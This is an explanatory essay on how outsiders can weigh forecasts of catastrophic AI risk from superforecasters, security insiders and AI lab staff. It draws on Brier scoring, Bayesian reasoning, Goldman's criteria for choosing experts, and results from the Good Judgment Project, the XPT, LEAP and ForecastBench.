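# Whose forecasts count as evidence on advanced AI risk: superforecasters, national security insiders and frontier lab staff

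## What makes a group's forecast evidence

Forecasts of the risk from advanced AI are probabilities that people assign to harms such as mass death or human extinction by a stated date. Most published figures come from surveys and forecasting tournaments. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked about human extinction from AI and about AI catastrophe, defined as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. In the XPT, the median AI expert gave extinction from AI by 2100 a 3% chance and the median superforecaster 0.38%, according to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay critical of such numbers. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had put the chance at 33%, and in *The Extinction Tournament* he found it "awkward" to be so far from both groups.

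People who cannot judge the risk from advanced AI themselves have to decide whose forecasts to take seriously before the outcome is known. If a forecast of human extinction came true, nobody would be alive to score it. Three groups have some claim to be considered first. Superforecasters ranked among the most accurate participants in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions that resolve within about a year. National security insiders work in intelligence, defence or security bodies and can see information closed to the public. Frontier lab staff are the employees and leaders of the companies that build the most capable AI models.

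In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent Cold War analysts disagreed at a basic level about how the conflict was going and what would come next (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). If people with such credentials could disagree that much, it was unclear what "expert" meant.

### Forecasts and scores

A probabilistic forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to an event. The forecaster has to describe the event clearly enough that people can later agree whether it happened. A single forecast is rarely right or wrong. If a forecaster gives rain a 30% chance and it rains, that may be bad luck or bad judgement, and it takes many forecasts to start telling the two apart.

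Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies: of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70%, about 70% happen. The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome,

BS = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Saying 50% to everything earns 0.25.

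Two forecasters predict ten events, of which seven happen. Forecaster A says 70% every time. A's squared error is 0.3² = 0.09 for each event that happens and 0.7² = 0.49 for each that does not, which averages to 0.21. A is perfectly calibrated but barely beats someone who always says 50%, who would average 0.25, because A cannot tell which events will happen. Forecaster B says 90% for the seven that happen and 20% for the other three. B's forecasts are a little underconfident but far more useful, with an average squared error of 0.019.

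Neither measure reveals much about skill on very rare events. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* describes two hypothetical forecasters. One knows the true probability of every event. The other knows it too but never goes below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. If they answered different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts for the Brier score to show reliably who is better. If they answered the same questions, most of the noise would cancel and something like 100,000 forecasts would be enough, but that is still far more than a person could realistically make. A forecaster with a fine record on ordinary questions could therefore be wildly off about a small risk, at least in the direction of overstating it.

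### How far a warning should move a belief

Suppose a reader is 5% confident that some danger is real, and a group then issues a warning. How much the warning should change the reader's confidence depends on the probability that the group would warn if the danger were real and the probability that it would warn if the danger were not real. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. By Bayes' rule, the odds after the warning equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio.

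A 5% belief that a danger is real is odds of 1 to 19. If a group warns with probability 0.6 when the danger is real and 0.3 when it is not, the ratio of those probabilities is 2, so its warning doubles the odds to 2 to 19 and raises the belief to about 9.5%. If a second group warns with probability 0.6 when the danger is real and 0.55 when it is not, the ratio is about 1.09 and its warning raises the belief to only 5.4%. Its warning is weaker evidence because it warns almost as often when there is no danger. The same arithmetic applies when a group stays quiet.

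| | Warns if danger is real | Warns if it is not | Belief after a warning | Belief after silence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First group | 0.6 | 0.3 | 9.5% | 2.9% |
| Second group | 0.6 | 0.55 | 5.4% | 4.5% |

Nobody knows these probabilities for any real group, so a layperson has to guess at them from what outsiders can see: how accurate the members' past forecasts were, what information they have access to, who pays them and whom they listen to.

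### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

*Experts* (Goldman 2001), a philosophy paper, lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use to choose between rival experts: the arguments they give, the agreement of other experts, third parties' appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), the rivals' interests and biases, and their track records.

Arguments help a novice least, because many of an expert's premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning the novice cannot check them. If one side answers every objection and the other does not, the novice may take that as a sign of better command of the subject, but a practised debater or a well-coached witness gives the same impression. Both sides of the AI risk debate have articulate people, so this kind of evidence will not help an outsider much.

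Agreement looks more promising, and here Goldman has a result that matters for everything that follows. Let X and Y be two experts who both believe a hypothesis H. The likelihood ratio of their joint belief is

[P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false)] × [P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)]

If Y is a blind follower of X, both probabilities in the second bracket are 1, the bracket equals 1, and Y adds nothing. Y also adds nothing if they go along with X only 40% of the time, provided that rate is the same whether H is true or false. If two groups each have a ratio of 2 and came to their views separately, together they raise a 5% belief to about 17%. If the second group is only repeating the first, the belief rises to just 9.5%. The number of experts who agree is therefore weak evidence until one knows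 how they came to agree. Credentials have the same weakness, because certifiers grant them to people who have mastered the methods, and accept the basic claims, that the certifiers themselves think fundamental.

On interests, Goldman cites a 1999 medical study of published research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A gap like this can arise without anyone lying. An interested source can still provide evidence, but how much depends on whether its conclusion favours its interests. Praise from a company-funded study is weak evidence, because 95% of such studies avoid an unfavourable verdict, while criticism from one would be much stronger evidence.

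Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, because claims that are hard to check now can become easy to check later. If someone predicts a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, hardly anyone can check the prediction today, but anyone there can check it on the day. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something, even if the novice never learns what. A forecast of AI catastrophe, however, can be checked only when it is too late to use.

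These five kinds of evidence reduce to four tests that an outsider can try to apply:

- Accuracy: how well did the group's earlier forecasts score, if the members stated them precisely and in advance?
- Access: can the members see something relevant that other people cannot?
- Incentives: do pay, career or loyalty push them towards one answer whatever the truth is?
- Independence: did they reach their view by a route that does not repeat other people's mistakes?

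The criterion of access comes from Goldman's comparison of experts with eyewitnesses, not from his list. A juror who did not see the crime can still find out whether the witness was at the scene and has good eyesight. The quality of a group's arguments is not a criterion here, though a reader who can follow them should use them. Accuracy and access are reasons to think a group's likelihood ratio is far from 1. Bad incentives usually move it closer to 1, and independence determines whether a second group's ratio multiplies the first or repeats it.

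A group's accuracy has to be judged by its forecasting scores, because professional standing is a poor substitute. Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* cites evidence that expert judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices, or even than chance. That seems too strong as a claim about all experts. Goldman points to doctors who pick one drug out of thousands and to the engineers who landed a spacecraft on the moon, and luck does not explain either. Plausibly, both views can be reconciled if expertise improves accuracy where people find out soon and often whether they were right, which forecasters of AI catastrophe do not.

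### The case for the three groups

No author seems to have proposed superforecasters, national security insiders and frontier lab staff together as the people to heed on AI risk. The case for the three combines positions that different people hold separately, and it is strongest if each group brings something the other two lack.

The case for superforecasters rests on their past accuracy. In the blog post *How Likely Is A Catastrophe Or Extinction Level Event?* (2023), the writer trusts them over domain experts, meaning people with professional knowledge of the subject, because they have "a better track record". The argument assumes that weighing evidence is a general skill, so someone who is good at it, and whose career doesn't depend on AI, should do well on a new subject after some reading. The organisers of the XPT were more guarded. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting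 Existential Risks”* presents both experts and superforecasters as groups with distinctive claims to knowledge, and claims a record for superforecasters only over "short time horizons".

The economist Tyler Cowen comes closest to making the case for national security insiders. In *Who are the real AI experts?* (2023), Cowen observes that security specialists confront dangerous risks all the time and have studied how destructive acts spread through a society and its economy. Few of them, as far as Cowen could see, had resigned to warn the world about AI. This is an argument from silence, and its force depends on how likely these people would be to speak up. If they would keep quiet with probability 0.95 when there was no serious danger, and with probability 0.9 when there was, because of secrecy rules and careers, their silence would lower a 5% belief in serious danger only to about 4.7%.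 Cowen's point about trained judgement does not depend on how outspoken they are.

The stronger argument for insiders, which Cowen does not make in that piece, is that some of them may read intelligence about foreign AI programmes or about attacks that never reached the news. If such material bears on the risk, skill with public information cannot make up for not having it.

Frontier lab staff work with models before release, see unpublished experiments, and know what their company plans to train next. Their leaders also have a fairly good recent forecasting record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. Company leaders had mostly overestimated it, but only slightly. A reader who took their promises for the next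 six months to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well. This is some reason to trust people close to the work, but the record belongs to leaders rather than staff in general, and it covers forecasts of how fast AI improves, so it has no direct bearing on how dangerous AI is.

All of this relies on a group's accuracy and its access to information. It doesn't settle whether incentives bias the group's forecasts or whether its members' views are independent. A lab employee may own shares in the company, and an intelligence analyst may have formed a view of AI from the same public papers as everyone else.

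### Three kinds of question

"AI risk" covers questions that call for different knowledge: how capable AI will become, how it will affect work, war and politics, and how likely a catastrophe is. Alexander answers them separately in *My AI Opinions*. He gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, based largely on benchmark trends. He gives a 50% chance that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs less than ten years later, and compares this with the personal computer, which took about 20 years to spread. He also gives a 20% chance, at the companies' current level of effort on safety, that the first AIs humans could no longer stop would want to eliminate the human population. He bases that figure mainly on the possibility that AI able to work out how to make other AIs safe may arrive before AI too powerful to stop. A person could be right about the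 first of these forecasts and badly wrong about the other two.

Capability forecasts are the easiest to check. Forecasters in a survey reviewed by Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* learned within a year how accurate they had been. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics, was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. Their median forecast for the Cybench benchmark was 20 percentage points too low.

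AI's effects are slower to appear, and forecasting them draws on other fields. In the Star Tribune's version of the column, Cowen argues that AI experts are not the experts on AI's broader implications, since working out how many AI systems would check and balance one another takes social science as well as computer science. The forum post *Is my view contrarian?* similarly argues that AI researchers know current methods but have usually thought little about long-term impacts. It calls the people who do specialise in those impacts "scholastic experts", who know the arguments well but have no special record of being right. There is also a selection effect, a bias that arises because people with certain views are more likely to join a group. Someone who thought general AI was far off would probably not build a career on it.

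On forecasts of catastrophe, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* describes a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Hardly anyone would believe it, because skill at predicting elections has no known bearing on aliens. The comparison is a little unfair to superforecasters, because AI catastrophe could involve wars, government decisions and failures of cooperation, which are close to what they forecast well. But it could also involve technical questions about controlling AI systems, where they have no comparable record.

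Nobody has properly measured how much forecasting skill carries over from short-range questions to long-range ones. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* cites a literature review by the researcher Luke Muehlhauser, which found no good data on whether people who forecast well over short ranges also do so over long ones. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters equal or beat the top humans on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how this success "decays" on other types of question. Human skill may decay too. A good short-range record probably still makes a superforecaster's view of AI catastrophe worth more than a stranger's, but present evidence doesn't show how much more.

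## How superforecasters are chosen and how good they are

Tetlock responded to the quarrels among Cold War analysts by collecting predictions that events could prove right or wrong. From 1987 to 2003, various experts gave him probabilities for political and economic events, some as much as five years ahead, such as whether apartheid would end without violence, whether a coup would remove Gorbachev and whether the United States would go to war in the Persian Gulf. He published the results in his 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*. By Harford's account, the experts did barely better than random guessing.

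The experts in the chimp comparison varied in accuracy. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that many of them did worse than chance, and all of them did worse than simple algorithms, including ones that just extended the recent trend. The most accurate experts were those Tetlock called foxes, who drew on many small ideas and doubted their ability to predict. The least accurate were hedgehogs, who explained as much as they could with one big idea. So fame and credentials were a poor guide to accuracy, but it was worth finding out whether anyone could identify the better forecasters in advance.

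### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 the US National Academy of Sciences published a report urging the intelligence agencies to track the accuracy of their analysts' probability judgements. The agencies' research arm, IARPA, then ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. Five university-based teams competed on hundreds of questions, most of which resolved within 12 months, as *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* describes. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won.

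IARPA chose the questions, so teams could not pick topics that suited them. One question was whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between 9 January and 1 April 2012, and another was whether Moody's would downgrade Greece's debt by the end of November 2011. The first two years had 199 questions, which were open for 109 days on average (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015, *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*).

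*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how the project recruited volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs. Volunteers needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of psychological and political tests. Most were American and 83% were men. The researchers randomly assigned them to different conditions. Some received 45 minutes of training in probability. Some worked alone, while others joined teams whose members shared news and criticised each other's reasoning.

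Forecasters could change their probabilities as often as they liked until a question closed. The project used the original Brier score, which adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome and runs from 0 to 2. On a yes-or-no question, this score is double that of the version that runs from 0 to 1. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.5. People could choose which questions to answer, so the researchers compared each score with other people's scores on the same question to keep anyone from improving their ranking by picking easy ones.

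After the first year, the project put the 60 top performers, about 2% of the field, in five elite teams of 12. These were the first superforecasters. The table gives average second-year scores on questions that stayed open for at least a month, grouped by when people made their forecasts.

| | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
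| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ordinary team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week a question was open as untrained people working alone were in the last week. Kokotajlo calculates that a forecaster who always says 80%, and is right 80% of the time, gets a Brier score of 0.32, which was roughly the middle of the field. One who always says 93%, and is right that often, scores about 0.13, close to the best individuals. Superforecasters were better calibrated than everyone else, but much of their lead came from distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not.

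The project's official entry combined many people's forecasts. The project's best algorithm gave some forecasters more weight than others, discounted older forecasts and then pushed the combined probability away from 50%. This last step, called extremizing, makes sense when people have different evidence, but not when they have all read the same article. If several people each arrive at 70% for partly different reasons, someone who knew all of their reasons would usually be more confident than 70%. A simple way to extremize is to square the odds, which turns 7 to 3 into 49 to 9, or about 84%.

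Kokotajlo reports that the official forecasts beat IARPA's control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, apparently measured by Brier score. They also beat a prediction market of professional analysts with classified information. Training, teams and statistics together produced those margins, so an individual superforecaster should get only part of the credit.

### Skill and luck

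Some forecasters would finish in the top 2% even if everyone were guessing. If the first year's top forecasters had only been lucky, their scores should have fallen back to the average in the second year.

Mellers, Stone and colleagues tested whether accuracy was mostly luck, using 743 people outside the elite teams who took part in both years and made at least 30 predictions. They picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions had closed, when people had attempted only about 15 questions on average, and followed both groups through the other 174. The gap in accuracy lasted for the full two years and averaged more than half a standard deviation. The internal consistency of people's scores across questions was 0.88, and it would have been close to zero if accuracy were mostly luck. People who did well on one region or type of question also tended to do well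 on others. This is decent evidence for a general skill at political forecasting.

Luck played some part. Kokotajlo gives a correlation of 0.65 between forecasters' performance in one year and the next. Someone who beats the average by one standard deviation this year should therefore beat it by about 0.65 standard deviations next year, losing around a third of the lead. About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, compared with the 2% or so expected from luck alone.

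Oddly, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues saw no sign of the original 60 falling back in their second year, probably because each had just gained 11 excellent teammates. Team membership improved accuracy for ordinary forecasters too, and the elite teams worked extraordinarily hard. Their second-year scores reflect both the skill that got them selected and the help they received afterwards, and can't alone show how much each contributed. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* calls superforecasters "partly discovered and partly created". An opinion a superforecaster gives alone after an afternoon's reading therefore deserves somewhat less trust than the tournament record suggests.

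Superforecasters were the top 2% of a pool of educated volunteers. Outperforming that pool is impressive, but it doesn't show that they could outperform the people who know most about a given subject.

### What the selection rewards

To do well in this kind of tournament, a forecaster should start from base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before. The project asked trained forecasters which of its principles they were using when they explained a forecast. According to Kokotajlo, using comparison classes, the groups of similar cases that base rates come from, was the only principle with a significant positive relationship to accuracy.

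Frequent updating also helps. Superforecasters made an average of 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams, and they answered 95 questions in the year, compared with 61. Scores counted every day a question was open, so people who followed the news and updated their forecasts promptly had an advantage over people with equally good first guesses who updated more slowly.

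Making fine distinctions between probabilities also seems to help. Tetlock's team found that superforecasters' scores got worse when the researchers rounded their forecasts to the nearest 5 percentage points, though Kokotajlo has since noted that the correct figure may be 10. Either way, the best forecasters could tell a 60% chance from a 75% one.

Personal traits correlated only weakly with accuracy in the 2015 study. The correlation was 0.23 for a test of abstract reasoning, about 0.2 for political knowledge and 0.10 for a questionnaire on open-mindedness. Working in a team had a higher correlation, at 0.30. Training improved accuracy by 6% to 11% each year, according to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*.

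Checking base rates and changing one's mind should be useful on almost any subject. Kokotajlo calls them general truth-finding skills, but concedes that base rates may not help with some questions about advanced AI. It is unclear which past events are comparable to the arrival of machines more capable than people. But people often say that their own case is unprecedented, and the tournament suggests that in geopolitics they are usually wrong to ignore history.

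### Long horizons, technical subjects and rare disasters

Superforecasters keep their advantage over regular forecasters when predicting events at least most of a year ahead. Across all four years of the tournament, they were more accurate 300 days ahead than regular forecasters were 100 days ahead. There is little evidence for longer periods. Kokotajlo thinks geopolitical events are somewhat predictable up to two years ahead and much harder to predict five, ten or twenty years ahead.

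Tetlock and colleagues later examined long-range forecasts about the spread of nuclear weapons and changes in national borders. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. This is some evidence that subject knowledge can help over long periods, at least on a slow-moving subject. It adds little to the case for superforecasters, because the advantage was for specialists and the study did not compare them with tournament winners.

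The selection method is hard to extend to long-range forecasts. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) recommends starting with thousands of forecasters, asking at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months and keeping the top 2%. Selecting people this way for skill at 20-year forecasts would take 20 years. An organiser could instead score people by how close their forecasts are to the crowd's consensus, which doesn't require waiting for outcomes. Closeness to the consensus is a fairly good sign of accuracy in short tournaments, but on AI catastrophe this scoring would penalise anyone who correctly saw a danger, or the lack of one, that the crowd had missed.

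IARPA's questions were political and economic, so the tournament also provides little evidence about forecasting on technical subjects. Atanasov and Himmelstein rank five kinds of evidence about forecasting skill roughly by strength. They put past accuracy first and expertise last, counting both knowledge tests and the facts on a person's CV as expertise. A professorship in machine learning is therefore weak evidence that someone forecasts well. But knowledge of politics did predict accuracy on political questions, and knowledge of AI may also help with questions about AI. Superforecasters have a weaker record on AI questions than they had in IARPA's tournament.

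According to Kokotajlo, IARPA tried to choose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%, which left out most very unlikely events. Success on these questions therefore shows little about whether a person can tell a 0.4% chance from a 3% chance, roughly the gap between superforecasters' and AI experts' estimates of the risk of human extinction.

An unlikely event can badly hurt a good forecaster's score. On 1 September 2011 the tournament asked whether government forces would be involved in a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at around 20%, roughly the share of earlier four-month periods with such an event, and lowered their forecasts as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question (lower is better),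 about what a steady forecast of 15% would have scored, and did worse than untrained people working alone, who scored 1.31.

The trained teams probably did nothing wrong. Lowering the odds of an event as its deadline approaches without incident is sensible, and over many questions it improves a forecaster's average score. One bad miss among 199 questions mattered little in the tournament, but good forecasts on other questions would not make up for a bad miss on human extinction.

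### Competition from AI systems

For about a decade, superforecasters could claim to be the most accurate source of short-range forecasts on world events. AI systems have now largely caught up. These systems are usually programs that search for news, split a question into parts, run several language models and combine their answers.

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, runs ForecastBench, a test that compares such systems with superforecasters. It uses questions whose answers nobody knows yet, so a model can't have memorised them. Half of the comparison uses "dataset" questions, which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and records of armed conflict. The other half uses "market" questions, which come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus and are often about one-off events. The maximum score is 100, for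 perfect foresight, and always answering 50% earns 50.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. In October, Harford gave scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models without special tuning. A score of 68.9 is equivalent to about 0.097 on the 0-to-1 Brier scale.

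"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal", because small real differences could easily go undetected in data like these. For Cassi's system the p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would turn up by chance about 41% of the time. For the xAI and Google DeepMind systems, the p-value was around 0.15.

A bigger problem is that the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, while the AI systems have been answering newer questions. The institute adjusts for difficulty with a statistical method that it acknowledges becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Harford said the new forecasts were still being gathered in October, and no results had appeared by early December.

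Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the matter, but some of its objections are good. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teamwork and updating are a large part of what makes them accurate. It also objects that many of the questions, even some market ones, are matters of looking up data. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a survey in which superforecasters made similar complaints. One respondent noted that with enough AI systems entering every two weeks, a system would eventually beat the human score by chance.

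ForecastBench's human score is the median forecast of a crowd of superforecasters, which usually beats most of the individuals in the crowd. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* argued that it was unfair to compare a single model with that median. The objection applies less to systems like Cassi's, which already combine several models.

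Good Judgment points out that AI systems see the current market price on market questions, so they could score well by repeating it. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with that price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked the market scores of the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August. None had clearly beaten the price once he allowed for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. This weakens the claim that AI has matched human judgement, but it also weakens the case for superforecasters, because their lead over the freely available market price was too small to be sure of.

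Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a test that avoids several of these problems. Ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site and for explaining their reasoning clearly, answer the same questions as the bots in the same season. They have three days for each question and can talk to one another. The bots can't see their answers. In spring 2026, the two groups had 99 scored questions in common.

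For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bot team's probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability for it. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20, meaning they gave the true outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. By spring 2026 the gap had narrowed to 1.25 points. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer gap of 0.26, far too small to distinguish from chance. When everyone competed as individuals, professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine the season before.

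The professionals have therefore led every time, but by summer their lead was negligible. Good Judgment's article had cited earlier Metaculus results, in which the professionals won "by a large margin", but the summer results no longer provide that support. Metaculus professionals are also a different group from Good Judgment's superforecasters, although the two groups are probably similar in skill.

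This suggests that much of superforecasters' skill was careful research, which software can do faster, though it doesn't make them less accurate than they were. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, Preseen, but he started as a sceptic. A year before he wrote *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he argued that AI could not compete with the best humans on political questions. He has since changed his mind, and now thinks people often use judgement as a shortcut for analysis they have no time to do.

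AI systems have also not yet filled the gaps in the superforecasters' record. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a market crash, they did significantly worse. The experts he spoke to thought the systems had improved since then but were still behind top superforecasters.

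Agreement between AI systems and human superforecasters is limited evidence that either is accurate. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked two AI systems whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. One said 7% and the other 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%. All three may be right, but nobody will know until 2040, and forecasters who share base rates and sources are hardly independent. When Alexander asked the AI systems about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, they gave 1% and 2.2%. He had hoped for a much higher number and decided that the question was probably outside what they were good at.

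## How well superforecasters and AI experts predicted AI progress

Superforecasters earned their reputation by forecasting politics and economics. The XPT shows how accurately they predicted AI progress, compared with people who work on AI. Both groups answered the same questions between June and October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, and the outcomes of some of those questions are now known.

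The tournament's 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a series of forum posts, reverses the two numbers, but the categories in the tournament's main report add up to 80 experts: 32 on AI, 15 on long-run risks in general, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear risks and nine on climate change. The forecasts of "AI experts" in the XPT therefore came from a few dozen people.

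The organisers recruited the experts by contacting university departments, company labs and organisations that work on existential risk, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Worry about AI is common in that movement, so this selection effect probably influenced the experts' views on catastrophe more than their forecasts of test scores.

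Participants worked through four stages over four months and forecast 172 questions, some about the next two years and some about 2100. Because nobody can pay people for accuracy about 2100, the organisers also gave bonuses for persuasive explanations and for correctly predicting what other participants would forecast. They hoped the two sides would learn from each other, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side moved the other much. Some of the reasons were mundane. Participants commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement described slow replies and teams of mostly anonymous usernames, and one remembered spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast. Another commenter gave dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts.

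### The scores so far

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, covering AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

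The institute also compared the forecasters with two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the recent trend. On average, individual forecasters were no more accurate than either rule. The median of all their forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, which made it slightly more accurate than the no-change rule but not the trend rule. The questions favored these rules because many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Tetlock's Cold War experts had also been less accurate than simple trend lines.

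The two groups were about equally accurate overall, but not on AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome on four measures of AI progress. MATH is a set of competition problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, and QuALITY tests the understanding of long passages. The last row covers gold-medal-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025.

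| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the experts were less wrong on all four outcomes. To judge how much this should raise trust in the experts on AI progress, we can treat the two columns as rival views and compare how well they predicted the results. If the four outcomes were independent, the ratios in the last column would multiply to about 65 (2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7). Someone who began with no preference between the groups would then be about 98% confident that the experts had the better view.

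But the four outcomes were not independent. Multiplying the probabilities as if they were gives about a 1 in 500 chance of all four happening for the experts, and about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters. Hardly any of them would have bet at those odds, because they knew that a model good at one of these tests would probably be good at the others. Epoch AI found that scores on a later set of benchmarks also tended to rise together, perhaps because one underlying ability drives them.

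At the other extreme, all four results may reflect the single surprise that language models improved faster than people expected in 2022. In that case it makes more sense to compare the average probabilities, 24.6% and 9.7%. The ratio falls to about 2.5 to 1, and someone who started undecided would be only about 72% confident in the experts.

An intermediate calculation counts the three written tests as one surprise and the Olympiad as another. Multiplying the tests' average ratio of about 2.5 by the Olympiad's 3.7 gives roughly 9 to 1 in the experts' favour. Even this probably overstates the evidence, since somebody who expected slow progress on MATH would expect it at the Olympiad too. The four results favour the experts, but they are much weaker evidence than they seem.

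The climate questions suggest another reason for caution. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. As on AI, the experts expected more from the technology than superforecasters did, but here they were further off. Perhaps specialists tend to be optimistic about how fast their technology will advance, which happened to make their forecasts more accurate on AI but not on hydrogen. Two fields are too few to tell, but the experts' lead on AI may not come entirely from knowing more about it.

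The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of various long-term risks, so picking the most accurate forecasters would not have settled the dispute about catastrophe.

### A panel that repeats

The XPT took place once, with volunteers, and ended before most people had used a chatbot. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys many of the same people every month and is due to run for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds, with 339 experts. The panel also includes about 60 superforecasters, reached through Good Judgment, and about 1,400 members of the public.

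The organisers looked for people whom a policymaker might consult: highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies, and researchers at policy institutes. Each question comes with background data and rules, fixed in advance, for deciding the answer. Part of the pay depends on accuracy. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey, compared with 44 for the median expert and 29 for the median member of the public, so the superforecasters' answers reflect more work and possibly more skill.

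LEAP's experts are a better sample than the XPT's, but most of the people on the organisers' lists did not take part. Of the 1,640 people on the industry list, 57 had completed at least one survey when the paper came out. Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to answers from underrepresented groups, and their main results hardly changed. This weighting corrects for traits the organisers can see, such as seniority, but not for differences in opinion between people who answer surveys about AI and people who ignore them.

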